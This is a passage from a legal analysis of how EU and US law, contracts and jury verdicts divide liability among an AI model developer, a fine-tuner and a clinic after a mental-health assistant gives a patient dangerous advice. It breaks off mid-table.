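The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them (Article 10(1)). The Directive makes this easier in two ways.

First, a defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible (Article 9). The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The duty applies only to defendants, because the Directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the fine-tuner therefore gains no right under the Directive to see the developer's test results, which is a good reason to sue both.

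Second, courts must make certain presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- It is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The preamble includes products that lack legally required logging.
- It is defective if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding.
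- A defect caused the harm if harm of that kind is typical of the defect.
- The court must presume a defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely.

The last presumption is the most useful for AI because the patient does not have to explain how the system works internally, or even how its workings make proof difficult. The patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the legislators wrote in the preamble that they meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Hacker and Holweg therefore overstate the effect when they call it a far-reaching reversal.

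These rules help the patient more against the fine-tuner than against the developer. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 20% of test conversations and the original model does so in 1%. The patient has strong evidence that the assistant is defective, and the fine-tuner is liable for the whole assistant. But the figures are little evidence of a defect in the developer's model. To hold the developer liable, the patient would need evidence that the model was also likely to be defective, for example that many customers' versions lost their safeguards after similar training.

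### One payment to the patient, then recourse

If the developer and fine-tuner are both liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full $10 million from either. Neither firm can reduce that sum by blaming the clinic for poor supervision, because a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability (Article 13(1)), although the patient's own fault can reduce it. No contract or national cap can limit what the firms owe the patient (Article 15).

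The firm that pays may then seek reimbursement, called recourse, from the others liable under the Directive (Article 14). The legislators left how to divide liability to national law and gave no percentages or list of factors. If the Directive does not make the clinic liable, recourse against it would also need a basis in national law.

National courts could compare the original and modified models to help divide the loss. In a related example about discrimination, Hacker and Holweg would let the fine-tuner and deployer recover everything from the developer if the original model already produced the discriminatory output. That rule would be too generous to a fine-tuner that skipped an inexpensive test for dangerous advice, so a court could instead make the developer pay most of the $10 million and leave the fine-tuner with a share.

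Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product loses its right of recourse against that supplier if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market and the manufacturer waived that right by contract. A supplier that belongs to a larger group does not qualify merely because it is small itself. The patient can still sue the supplier despite the waiver.

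The rule protects small suppliers from their customers, but in AI the supplier is often the larger firm. A five-person fine-tuner that licenses a model from a large developer is the customer, so the rule does not help it. The rule could help if a large health company put the fine-tuned model into its own app, because the fine-tuner would then be the component supplier.

### Whether the clinic is liable

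A clinic that only uses someone else's assistant is not liable as a manufacturer, but it could become liable as one depending on how it presents and supplies the product.

| What the clinic does | Likely status | Liability without fault |
|---|---|---|
| Staff consult the assistant while treating patients | User of a product, providing a service | None under the Directive |
| Gives patients access to the fine-tuner's branded app | Distributor (Article 4(14)) | Only if it cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request (Article 8(3)) |
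| Presents the assistant as its own by putting its name on it | Manufacturer (Article 4(10)(b)) | Full |
| Develops its own assistant from a general-purpose model | Manufacturer, even if the assistant is for its own use (Article 4(10)(a) and (c)) | Full |

In the second row, a clinic that buys directly from an American fine-tuner with no importer or representative in Europe may have nobody to name, and could owe the patient the full sum as if it had made the assistant. In the last row, writing a page of instructions for a general-purpose chatbot may be too little to count as developing a product, but adding documents, tools and a separate app makes the case much stronger. Public hospitals are not automatically exempt, since the preamble includes products made for publicly funded services.

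The clinic in the first row is not strictly liable, but the patient could still bring other claims against it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a French hospital whose defective heated mattress had burned a patient during surgery. It held that the 1985 directive did not cover a service provider that used a product it had not made, and that France could hold the hospital liable without fault under its own rules. The new Directive likewise preserves national claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness (Article 2(4)(b)). In most countries the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless, for instance because no clinician reviewed conversations with patients in crisis.

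### Fault claims without an AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Mozilla warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses and consumers with fragmented rules across 27 countries.

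National law now has to cover claims against careless users such as the clinic, and harms outside the Product Liability Directive, including defamation and most financial loss. It may also have to cover accidents during testing, because the Directive does not make a manufacturer liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. In these cases the claimant usually has to prove fault without the help of the Directive's disclosure duties and presumptions. Hacker and Holweg think an individual sometimes cannot meet this burden when several firms contributed to the system.

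Existing fault law can still help claimants. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete suggestions were violating someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models, and to fine-tuners and deployers as well as developers. Under that approach, a clinic that kept using the assistant after a patient reported dangerous advice would struggle to defend itself. German, Dutch and Austrian law also allow damages claims for breaches of statutes that protect individuals. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute, but a claimant could use it only against a firm that had broken a duty already in force.

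The withdrawal remains controversial. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not compensate injured people such as the patient. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the value chain, one of the problems the withdrawal left unsolved.

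### How far member states have got

Member states must have the Product Liability Directive in national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found the following:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
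| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German Bundestag later scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria published a draft and took comments until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

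Late transposition matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A patient in a country that has missed the deadline may therefore have to rely on older legislation that has no provisions on software.

The laws will also differ in places, even though Article 3 generally forbids states to depart from the Directive. Covington (2025), a law firm that updated its comparison in August 2026, and Reed Smith identify several differences that could affect the patient's case:

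- Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it.
- Finland and Sweden use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumptions.
- The German and Slovak drafts omit the special waiver for small software suppliers. The German government considered it unnecessary because firms can already agree to such terms under contract law.
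- Denmark's draft makes a distributor liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. A Danish clinic that gave patients the fine-tuner's app could have to justify its conduct even after naming the manufacturer.

The Danish rule may conflict with the Directive. Denmark relies on the exception for national claims based on grounds other than defectiveness, but its rule applies only after the injured person has proved a defect. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the two are compatible.

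## How courts divide a judgment among several defendants

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, American state law has detailed rules for dividing a loss among liable firms, but the rules differ by state on who bears the loss when one firm cannot pay. Suppose again that the patient's loss is $10 million and that a jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the fine-tuner and 20% to the clinic. If all three can pay and none settles, in most states they end up paying $3 million, $5 million and $2 million respectively. The amounts vary more between states if the fine-tuner goes bankrupt or settles separately with the patient.

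The usual guide to these rules is the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2000). State laws differed so much that the Institute wrote five versions of the central rule and left each state to follow its own. Vandall points out in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* that apportionment affects the substance of suits against two or more defendants, whether they are solvent or bankrupt.

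### Who absorbs an unpaid share

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $10 million from any of the three firms. This was the traditional American rule when several wrongdoers caused a single injury. Its defenders argue that each firm helped to cause the entire injury, so if one goes bankrupt, the other liable firms should cover its share rather than an innocent patient.

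Joint and several liability can be hard on a wealthy defendant who was only slightly at fault. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé rammed her car on a driving ride at Disney World. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court still held Disney liable for 86% of the damages, everything except her own share.

Many states have since limited joint liability or replaced it with several liability, under which each firm owes only its own percentage. Arizona abolished joint liability in 1987, according to *12.3.4 Special Problems Under UCATA*, a guide to that state's law, and Florida abolished most of what remained in 2006. If the fine-tuner has no money, the patient in those states collects $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the clinic, and the other $5 million goes unpaid.

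Reallocation is a compromise from the Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977, a model statute that states can adopt. If a share cannot be collected, the court spreads it over the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer and the clinic have shares of 30% and 20%, so they split the uncollected $5 million three to two. In total, the developer pays $6 million and the clinic pays $4 million.

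A patient who is partly at fault also absorbs some of the shortfall when a defendant can't pay. Suppose damages are $10 million and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the fine-tuner, 20% to the clinic and 10% to the patient for ignoring a warning. If the fine-tuner can't pay its $4 million, the court divides that amount among the developer, clinic and patient in the ratio 3:2:1, and the patient receives about $8.3 million instead of $9 million.

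Other states combine joint liability with several liability. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost income, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. The table assumes that the patient is not at fault, that the fine-tuner pays nothing, and that economic losses make up $6 million of the $10 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient receives |
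|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| California's division by type of loss | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability with reallocation | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability without reallocation | $3–8 million | $2–7 million | $10 million |

The last row has ranges because the firm the patient chooses to collect from may also have to bear the fine-tuner's share. If the developer pays the full $10 million and can recover only the clinic's $2 million share, it bears $8 million.

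California also has an exception for some defective product cases. A 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams cites a ruling that strictly liable defendants in the same chain of distribution are jointly responsible for all of the damage, including pain and suffering, when a defective product is the only cause. A later court acknowledged that California judges disagree about this. If the exception applied to a fine-tuner and the developer of its defective model, the developer could owe the entire $10 million.

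Some states use a threshold instead. In Texas, a defendant is jointly liable only if its share exceeds 50%, so a fine-tuner at exactly 50% would owe just its own $5 million. (*Joint and Several Liability*, by ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, gives Texas's threshold as "50% or more".) Iowa's threshold includes 50%, but joint liability there covers only economic losses. Neither version would help the patient here, because a threshold imposes joint liability on the firm with the largest share of the blame, and that firm is bankrupt.

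In Washington, the defendants against whom the court enters judgment are jointly liable for their combined shares if the plaintiff was not at fault. A bill in the state legislature proposed reallocating uncollectible shares when the plaintiff was at fault.

### Firms missing from the courtroom

Percentages of fault must add up to 100, so a defendant under several liability pays less when the jury assigns some of the blame to someone else. Texas lets defendants designate other responsible parties without bringing them into the suit. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill from a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, would allow the same if the defendant gives notice and presents enough evidence against the absent party.

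Several liability could hurt people injured by AI products. Suppose a patient wins a $10 million judgment against a small fine-tuner that built its assistant on open weights from a foreign developer, which American courts cannot reach. If the fine-tuner persuades the jury that the developer was 60% responsible, the patient loses $6 million. Only the patient has much reason to defend the absent developer at trial, and the patient probably knows the least about how it trained the model. Under joint liability, the fine-tuner would owe the full judgment and would have to pursue the developer for its share.

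### Comparing a careless firm with a blameless one

A jury may have to compare firms that are liable for different reasons. The clinic may be negligent because no clinician reviewed its patients' conversations, while the developer may be strictly liable for a defective model even though it took reasonable care. It is hard to see how a jury can assign percentages of blame to the two firms when the developer did nothing blameworthy.

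The 1977 uniform act deals with this by definition. It counts conduct that makes a party strictly liable as "fault". The Restatement avoids that stretch by asking jurors to assign "responsibility", and it gives them two things to consider:

- the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how aware of the risk it was, or how indifferent to it;
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

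According to its official comments, negligence and strict liability cannot be compared precisely, but courts often weigh things with no common unit, as when they balance a product's safety against its usefulness.

In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart broke and injured a customer's foot, and a California jury awarded her $25,000. The jury found the supermarket both negligent and strictly liable, and the cart's maker only strictly liable. It assigned 80% of the responsibility to the supermarket and 20% to the maker. The trial judge ordered an equal split under California's contribution statute, but the state's Supreme Court restored the jury's percentages. The negligent supermarket therefore owed most of the award, but the maker, though not found negligent, still owed a share because its product had failed.

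A jury could treat the mental-health case in the same way. If the developer's model had a defect that nobody knew about, and the fine-tuner skipped an inexpensive test that would have revealed it, the awareness factor counts mainly against the fine-tuner. The developer's share should rise if its own tests had revealed the defect and it sold the model without telling anyone. The law gives little guidance on how large either adjustment should be. On the same evidence, one jury could assign the developer 15% and another 40%, and an appeals court would probably uphold both figures.

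### Contribution

If the patient collects the full $10 million from the developer, the developer can claim contribution of $5 million from the fine-tuner and $2 million from the clinic. It can bring them into the patient's lawsuit or sue them afterwards.

Courts long refused such claims. An English decision of 1799 held that wrongdoers could not ask a court to divide their losses, and most American states followed it well into the twentieth century. The Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act, which many states adopted at least in part, allowed these claims. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a tort.) The 1955 version divided the loss into "pro rata" shares, and Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* notes that this means equal shares. Each of the three firms would bear $3.33 million, however careless it had been.

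Most states now divide contribution by fault, as the 1977 act does. An Alaska Legislature analysis of one bill calls this change a natural consequence of comparative fault. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), California's Supreme Court reached a similar result without a statute. A teenager seriously injured in a novice motorcycle race had sued the organisers. The court allowed the organisers to seek a share of the damages from his parents, whom he had not sued, for supervising him carelessly. A fine-tuner could likewise seek a share from a developer that the patient had not sued.

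A firm owes contribution only if it was liable to the injured person. If the component-supplier rule protects the developer from the patient's claim, it generally also protects the developer from the fine-tuner's contribution claim. The fine-tuner is better placed than the patient to overcome that rule because it has its own training records and test results. But if the developer was not a party to the patient's lawsuit, the findings in that lawsuit do not bind the developer, and the fine-tuner must prove its case again.

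Contribution matters much less under several liability, since no firm has to pay more than its own share in the first place.

### Indemnity without a contract

Indemnity moves the entire loss from one firm to another. Contracts often provide for it, but the law also grants it without an agreement in a few situations. Under the Restatement, a seller can recover everything it paid, plus reasonable legal expenses, from the firm that supplied the product if the seller was liable only because it sold the product and was not itself at fault.

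An online store that sells the mental-health assistant unchanged, without knowing of the danger, is strictly liable as a seller in some states. If the store pays the patient $10 million and its lawyers $500,000, it can claim $10.5 million from the fine-tuner. Contribution based on fault would often divide the damages similarly, since the store did nothing wrong, but it would not normally cover the legal costs.

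The jury found the clinic 20% responsible, so the clinic was at fault and could not use this rule. It has only a claim for contribution. Even a careful clinic might have trouble using the rule, because it provides a service and courts may not consider it a seller.

The fine-tuner will also struggle to obtain indemnity from the developer, because it did more than pass on the developer's model. It retrained the model and designed a new product around it. Its claim is strongest if the original model already gave the same dangerous advice and no reasonable test would have exposed the problem. Even then, a court may prefer to divide the loss by percentages.

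A Texas statute is more generous to sellers. It requires a manufacturer to indemnify an innocent seller for the cost of a product liability suit, and it counts component makers as manufacturers. If the fine-tuner were bankrupt, the online store might therefore be able to claim from the developer, as long as the patient had alleged a defect in the model and the court accepted that the software was a product. When Arizona abolished joint liability, it left existing rights to indemnity in place.

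### When one firm settles

Suppose the fine-tuner settles with the patient for $2 million before trial, and the jury later assigns it half of the responsibility. The court must decide how much the settlement reduces the claim against the other two. There are two main methods:

- A *dollar credit* subtracts what the fine-tuner paid. The developer and the clinic owe $8 million, which they would divide into $4.8 million and $3.2 million.
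- A *share credit* subtracts the fine-tuner's percentage. The others owe $5 million, divided into $3 million and $2 million.

With a dollar credit, the patient receives the full $10 million, but the developer and the clinic pay the difference between the fine-tuner's share and its low settlement. They usually cannot recover that difference from the fine-tuner, because a good-faith settlement protects it from contribution claims. The patient could therefore settle cheaply with a friendly firm and leave a rich developer to pay most of the judgment. Courts guard against this by checking whether the settlement was made in good faith, though a low figure may just reflect how little money the fine-tuner has.

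With a share credit, the patient bears the consequences of the settlement, good or bad. Here the patient receives only $7 million in total, but would have received $11 million if the fine-tuner had paid $6 million.

The 1955 uniform act uses a dollar credit. The 1977 act uses a share credit, which reduces the claim by the settling party's "equitable share of the obligation" (quoted in Settling Cases' *Section 3.16 Conflicts Between the Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act*, 2014). The Iowa Supreme Court treated the share credit as central to the 1977 act in *Thomas v. Solberg* (1989), and it is also the Restatement's preferred method.

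The US Supreme Court chose the share credit for maritime cases in *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), which involved a supply chain. A crane's hook broke and caused $2.1 million of damage. One company built the crane, another made the hook, and three others supplied the slings. The sling suppliers settled for $1 million, and the jury assigned 38% of the responsibility to the hook's maker. The Court held that the maker owed 38% of the loss, or $798,000. Under the dollar credit, which the lower court had used, the maker would have owed only $470,000 because the sling suppliers had paid more than their share.

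The share credit seems better suited to AI supply chains because a developer can predict its own exposure without knowing what a customer paid in a confidential settlement. But the jury must still decide the fine-tuner's share of responsibility after the fine-tuner has left the case. The patient, who earlier accused the fine-tuner of negligence, then has to defend its conduct.

### Division by fault, by cause or in equal parts

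Before assigning percentages, a court asks whether it can separate the injuries. According to an article by Schachtman Law, firms do not share liability for distinct injuries, or for an injury that the court can reasonably divide by cause. If the patient lost $1 million in wages after an earlier episode, before the clinic began using the assistant, the clinic owes nothing for those wages.

The rest of the loss has no natural division, because the developer's model and the fine-tuner's training combined to produce one piece of advice and one injury. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that uncertainty about causation is not unique to AI. Medical negligence cases raise similar problems, because nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to proper treatment. Courts have dealt with those cases without a new body of law, mainly by estimating probabilities. Such an estimate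 may show that two firms both contributed to an injury without showing how to divide the loss between them.

The earlier test results illustrate the problem. Dangerous advice appeared in 1% of the original model's runs, 20% after fine-tuning, and 2% when a rival's model received the same fine-tuning. The effects of the developer's and fine-tuner's work therefore overlapped.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, offers a way to divide overlapping effects. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each cause increases the result. For *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is:

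share of *i* = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of the other causes, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the harm those causes produce on their own. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.

Assume that the rival's model never gives dangerous advice before fine-tuning. The calculation then needs only two orders:

| Order | Increase from the developer's model | Increase from fine-tuning |
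|---|---|---|
| Developer's model first | 0% to 1%: 1 point | 1% to 20%: 19 points |
| Fine-tuning first | 2% to 20%: 18 points | 0% to 2%: 2 points |
| Average | 9.5 points | 10.5 points |

The averages add up to 20 points. If these were the only two causes, the developer would bear 47.5% of the loss, or $4.75 million, and the fine-tuner $5.25 million.

The method also works when two causes are each sufficient to trigger a third. Suppose the model has a hidden flaw that produces dangerous advice whenever something makes the model more agreeable. The fine-tuner's training and the clinic's instructions both do this. Removing only one of them would not prevent the injury, so each firm could argue that the injury would have happened without it. Courts have long rejected that excuse where each cause was enough to do the damage. The three causes can be added in six orders. The developer's flaw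 completes the harm in four, the training in one and the instructions in one. The developer would therefore bear $6.67 million, and the fine-tuner and the clinic $1.67 million each.

That result shows why the Shapley value should not replace a jury's judgment. It measures how much each cause mattered but ignores how careless anyone was. A fine-tuner that ignored an obvious danger would pay $1.67 million, while a developer that could not have discovered the flaw would pay four times as much. The shares would also change if the expert compared the system with a different rival model or used a different standard of careful fine-tuning. And the expert must test every combination, which means eight versions of the system for three firms and 32 for five.

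The calculation would be more useful as evidence of the causal connection that jurors should consider under the Restatement. They could start from $4.75 million and $5.25 million and adjust for what each firm knew and which precautions it skipped. Equal division is simpler and needs no experiments, but it is hard to defend when such evidence is available.

### How juries have split responsibility

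No jury has yet divided liability for an injury between a foundation model's developer and a firm that adapted the model. The most similar verdicts come from cases about driver assistance and social media.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up his phone, and his car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that a federal jury in August 2025 assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. CBT News puts the total award at $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's 33% share of the remaining $129 million in compensation is about $42.6 million.

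The driver had settled before the trial, according to another CBT News report. Under the old joint liability rule from the Disney case, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, less a credit for that settlement, but under several liability it avoided most of that sum.

The percentage may also affect the punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese-language report (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million and would cut the award sharply, while one based on the full $129 million would be $387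 million and would not reduce it.

The verdict suggests that a user's carelessness does not necessarily relieve an AI supplier of responsibility. It is only partly relevant to fine-tuning, because Tesla built both the car and the software.

The Los Angeles social media verdict of March 2026 divided responsibility between two competing platforms. The plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It divided a further $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions. The jurors only had to find that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, not that the platforms were the only cause.

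TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The *Verdict Form* had the jury divide 100% between Meta and YouTube alone, so the 70% and 30% shares don't account for any responsibility TikTok and Snap had. Meta and YouTube might have received smaller shares if the form had included the other two companies. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

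Later cases have produced no further splits. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before jury selection. In October, Meta settled with the plaintiffs in another case, leaving Snap as a defendant (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026)). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to children's mental health, but the order concerned only Meta (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

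### Contribution claims against AI suppliers

As of early December 2026, no fine-tuner or deployer appears to have sued a foundation model developer for contribution after paying an injured person. *Garcia* settled before a jury could divide responsibility between the app's maker and its alleged supplier, and in most suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has no upstream model supplier to pursue.

One complaint over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University names both OpenAI and the accused gunman as defendants. OpenAI might want a jury to assign him nearly all of the responsibility, but Florida's Supreme Court made that difficult in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a shooting in a shop's car park. The court held that a careless defendant cannot reduce its share by blaming a deliberate criminal whose attack it should have guarded against.

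In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect companies that use AI agents to face penalties when the agents cause damage, and then to fight back in "another layer of litigation". The first contribution claim may well come from such a company, because a business with assets is worth suing and has a reason to recover what it pays. Such a claim would be most likely in a state that keeps joint liability, where a deployer that is 20% responsible can owe the whole loss.

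## Contracts, insolvency and insurance

By default, a jury's percentages determine what the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic each owe. But the firms usually have contracts with one another, and an indemnity in those contracts can shift the cost. Contracts may also contain a liability cap, which limits what the firms can recover from each other, and a disclaimer, which removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise imply.

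### Who indemnifies whom

Developers mostly limit the indemnities they give customers to copyright and other intellectual property. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe, Shutterstock and Anthropic all offered this protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Neither Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* nor OpenAI's *Services Agreement* indemnifies customers when a model's advice injures someone. One plausible reason is that developers choose the training data, which create much of the copyright risk, whereas the risk of injury depends heavily on how the customer uses the model.

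Customers give developers broader indemnities in return. The table compares the two agreements with Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version of its agreement. *OpenAI business terms*, a summary by the tracking service ConductAtlas, lists the same cap for the January 2026 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
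| Developer indemnifies customer for | IP claims | IP claims | Nothing |
| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to inputs and other data it supplies, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its application, its inputs and outputs, or a breach of the agreement | Any outside claim arising from its use or distribution of the model |
| Cap on other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No fixed sum, but no liability for lost profits or indirect losses |
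| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | The service will match its documentation | None ("as is") |

Some open-weight licences are less demanding. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for its Qwen3 models, disclaims liability but does not require a general indemnity from users.

The Anthropic and OpenAI liability caps protect both sides but don't apply to indemnities. The developer's uncapped indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, while the customer may owe an unlimited sum over an injury. If the fine-tuner built the mental-health assistant on OpenAI's service, the assistant would be the fine-tuner's application, and the fine-tuner would probably have to indemnify OpenAI against the patient's suit, even if the fine-tuner had followed every rule.

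Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but "inputs" include whatever users type, so Anthropic could argue that any suit over a conversation relates to inputs. The fine-tuner could reply that the indemnity excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

The caps could also defeat most of a contribution claim. Suppose the fine-tuner, which spent $50,000 on access in the previous year, pays the patient the full $10 million and seeks $3 million from the developer. Anthropic's cap expressly extends to negligence and strict product liability, so Anthropic could argue that it owes at most $50,000. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the Agreement", so the fine-tuner could more easily argue that a contribution claim falls outside it. Both companies require arbitration of disputes with customers. Because arbitration is usually private, the first contribution claim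 against a developer may go unnoticed by the public and set no precedent.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and medical use

Customers lose some of their IP protection when they change the product. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's modifications, data, or combination of the service with other technology. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* excluded "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. Its newer agreement mentions only modification by others. A customer could argue that OpenAI itself modifies the model when it runs the fine-tuning on its servers.

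OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) support that argument. They remove IP protection for a model's output if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. That exclusion would be unnecessary if fine-tuned models had no protection at all. The terms also remove protection if the customer disabled or ignored safety features.

These exclusions give fine-tuners little reason to prevent injuries. A fine-tuner that removes a model's refusals may lose its protection against copyright claims, but that protection never covered injury claims. It faces a larger risk if removing the refusals breaks the developer's usage rules, because it may then have to indemnify the developer.

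Under the same terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI could cite this clause to argue that it never supplied a component for mental-health care. The patient could point to another clause, in which OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the product's information and exercise independent judgment about patients. That product is evidence that OpenAI expects clinicians to use its models.

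### Surveys of AI contracts

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output while making them responsible for its correctness and legality. Replit also requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of its platform. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) found a similar pattern in the consumer terms of six generative AI services, all of which disclaimed quality, even for paying users.

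Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors with the wider market for online software.

| Term in the vendor's contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
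| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against IP claims, so the copyright protection that large developers offer is not typical. Mack does not state how many AI contracts are in the sample, so the small differences in liability caps may mean little. Caps appear to be ordinary software practice, but the low rate of performance promises is more distinctive.

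Customers with bargaining power can negotiate better terms than the published ones. Some vendor contracts set a second, usually higher liability cap for particular claims, such as data breaches and indemnities. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), which covers vendor contracts in general, found these second caps in just over 6% of vendors' standard forms but more than 32% of negotiated agreements. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* adds that more expensive enterprise plans can include higher caps. A hospital chain might obtain such terms, but a five-person fine-tuner will probably have to accept the standard ones.

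### Limits on what contracts can do

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If the assistant's advice leads a patient to injure a bystander, the bystander can sue the developer even if the fine-tuner agreed in its licence to indemnify the developer. The indemnity only lets the developer seek repayment from the fine-tuner afterwards.

The patient may have accepted terms of use before opening the assistant, but the law limits the effect of such terms on injury claims. Under section 18 of the Restatement on product liability, sellers' disclaimers and liability caps do not defeat an otherwise valid claim for injury by a new product. A clinic providing a service may not be able to rely on a waiver either. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission, partly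 because a person who needs treatment has little bargaining power. In Europe, contracts cannot reduce manufacturers' liability under the Product Liability Directive.

Courts are more willing to enforce these clauses between businesses, with some exceptions. California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, and California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe. Texas courts enforce a promise to cover another firm's negligence only if the contract states this expressly. OpenAI's indemnity clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence, so under a rule like Texas's it might not cover OpenAI's share of the liability. Some legislators would ban firms from shifting liability by contract.

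### A $10 million promise from a firm with $1 million

Suppose the clinic builds the assistant itself by writing instructions for the developer's model. It promises to indemnify the developer in full, but has only $1 million in assets and no insurance. A jury awards the patient $10 million and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer and 70% to the clinic.

| Situation | Patient receives | Developer bears | Clinic bears |
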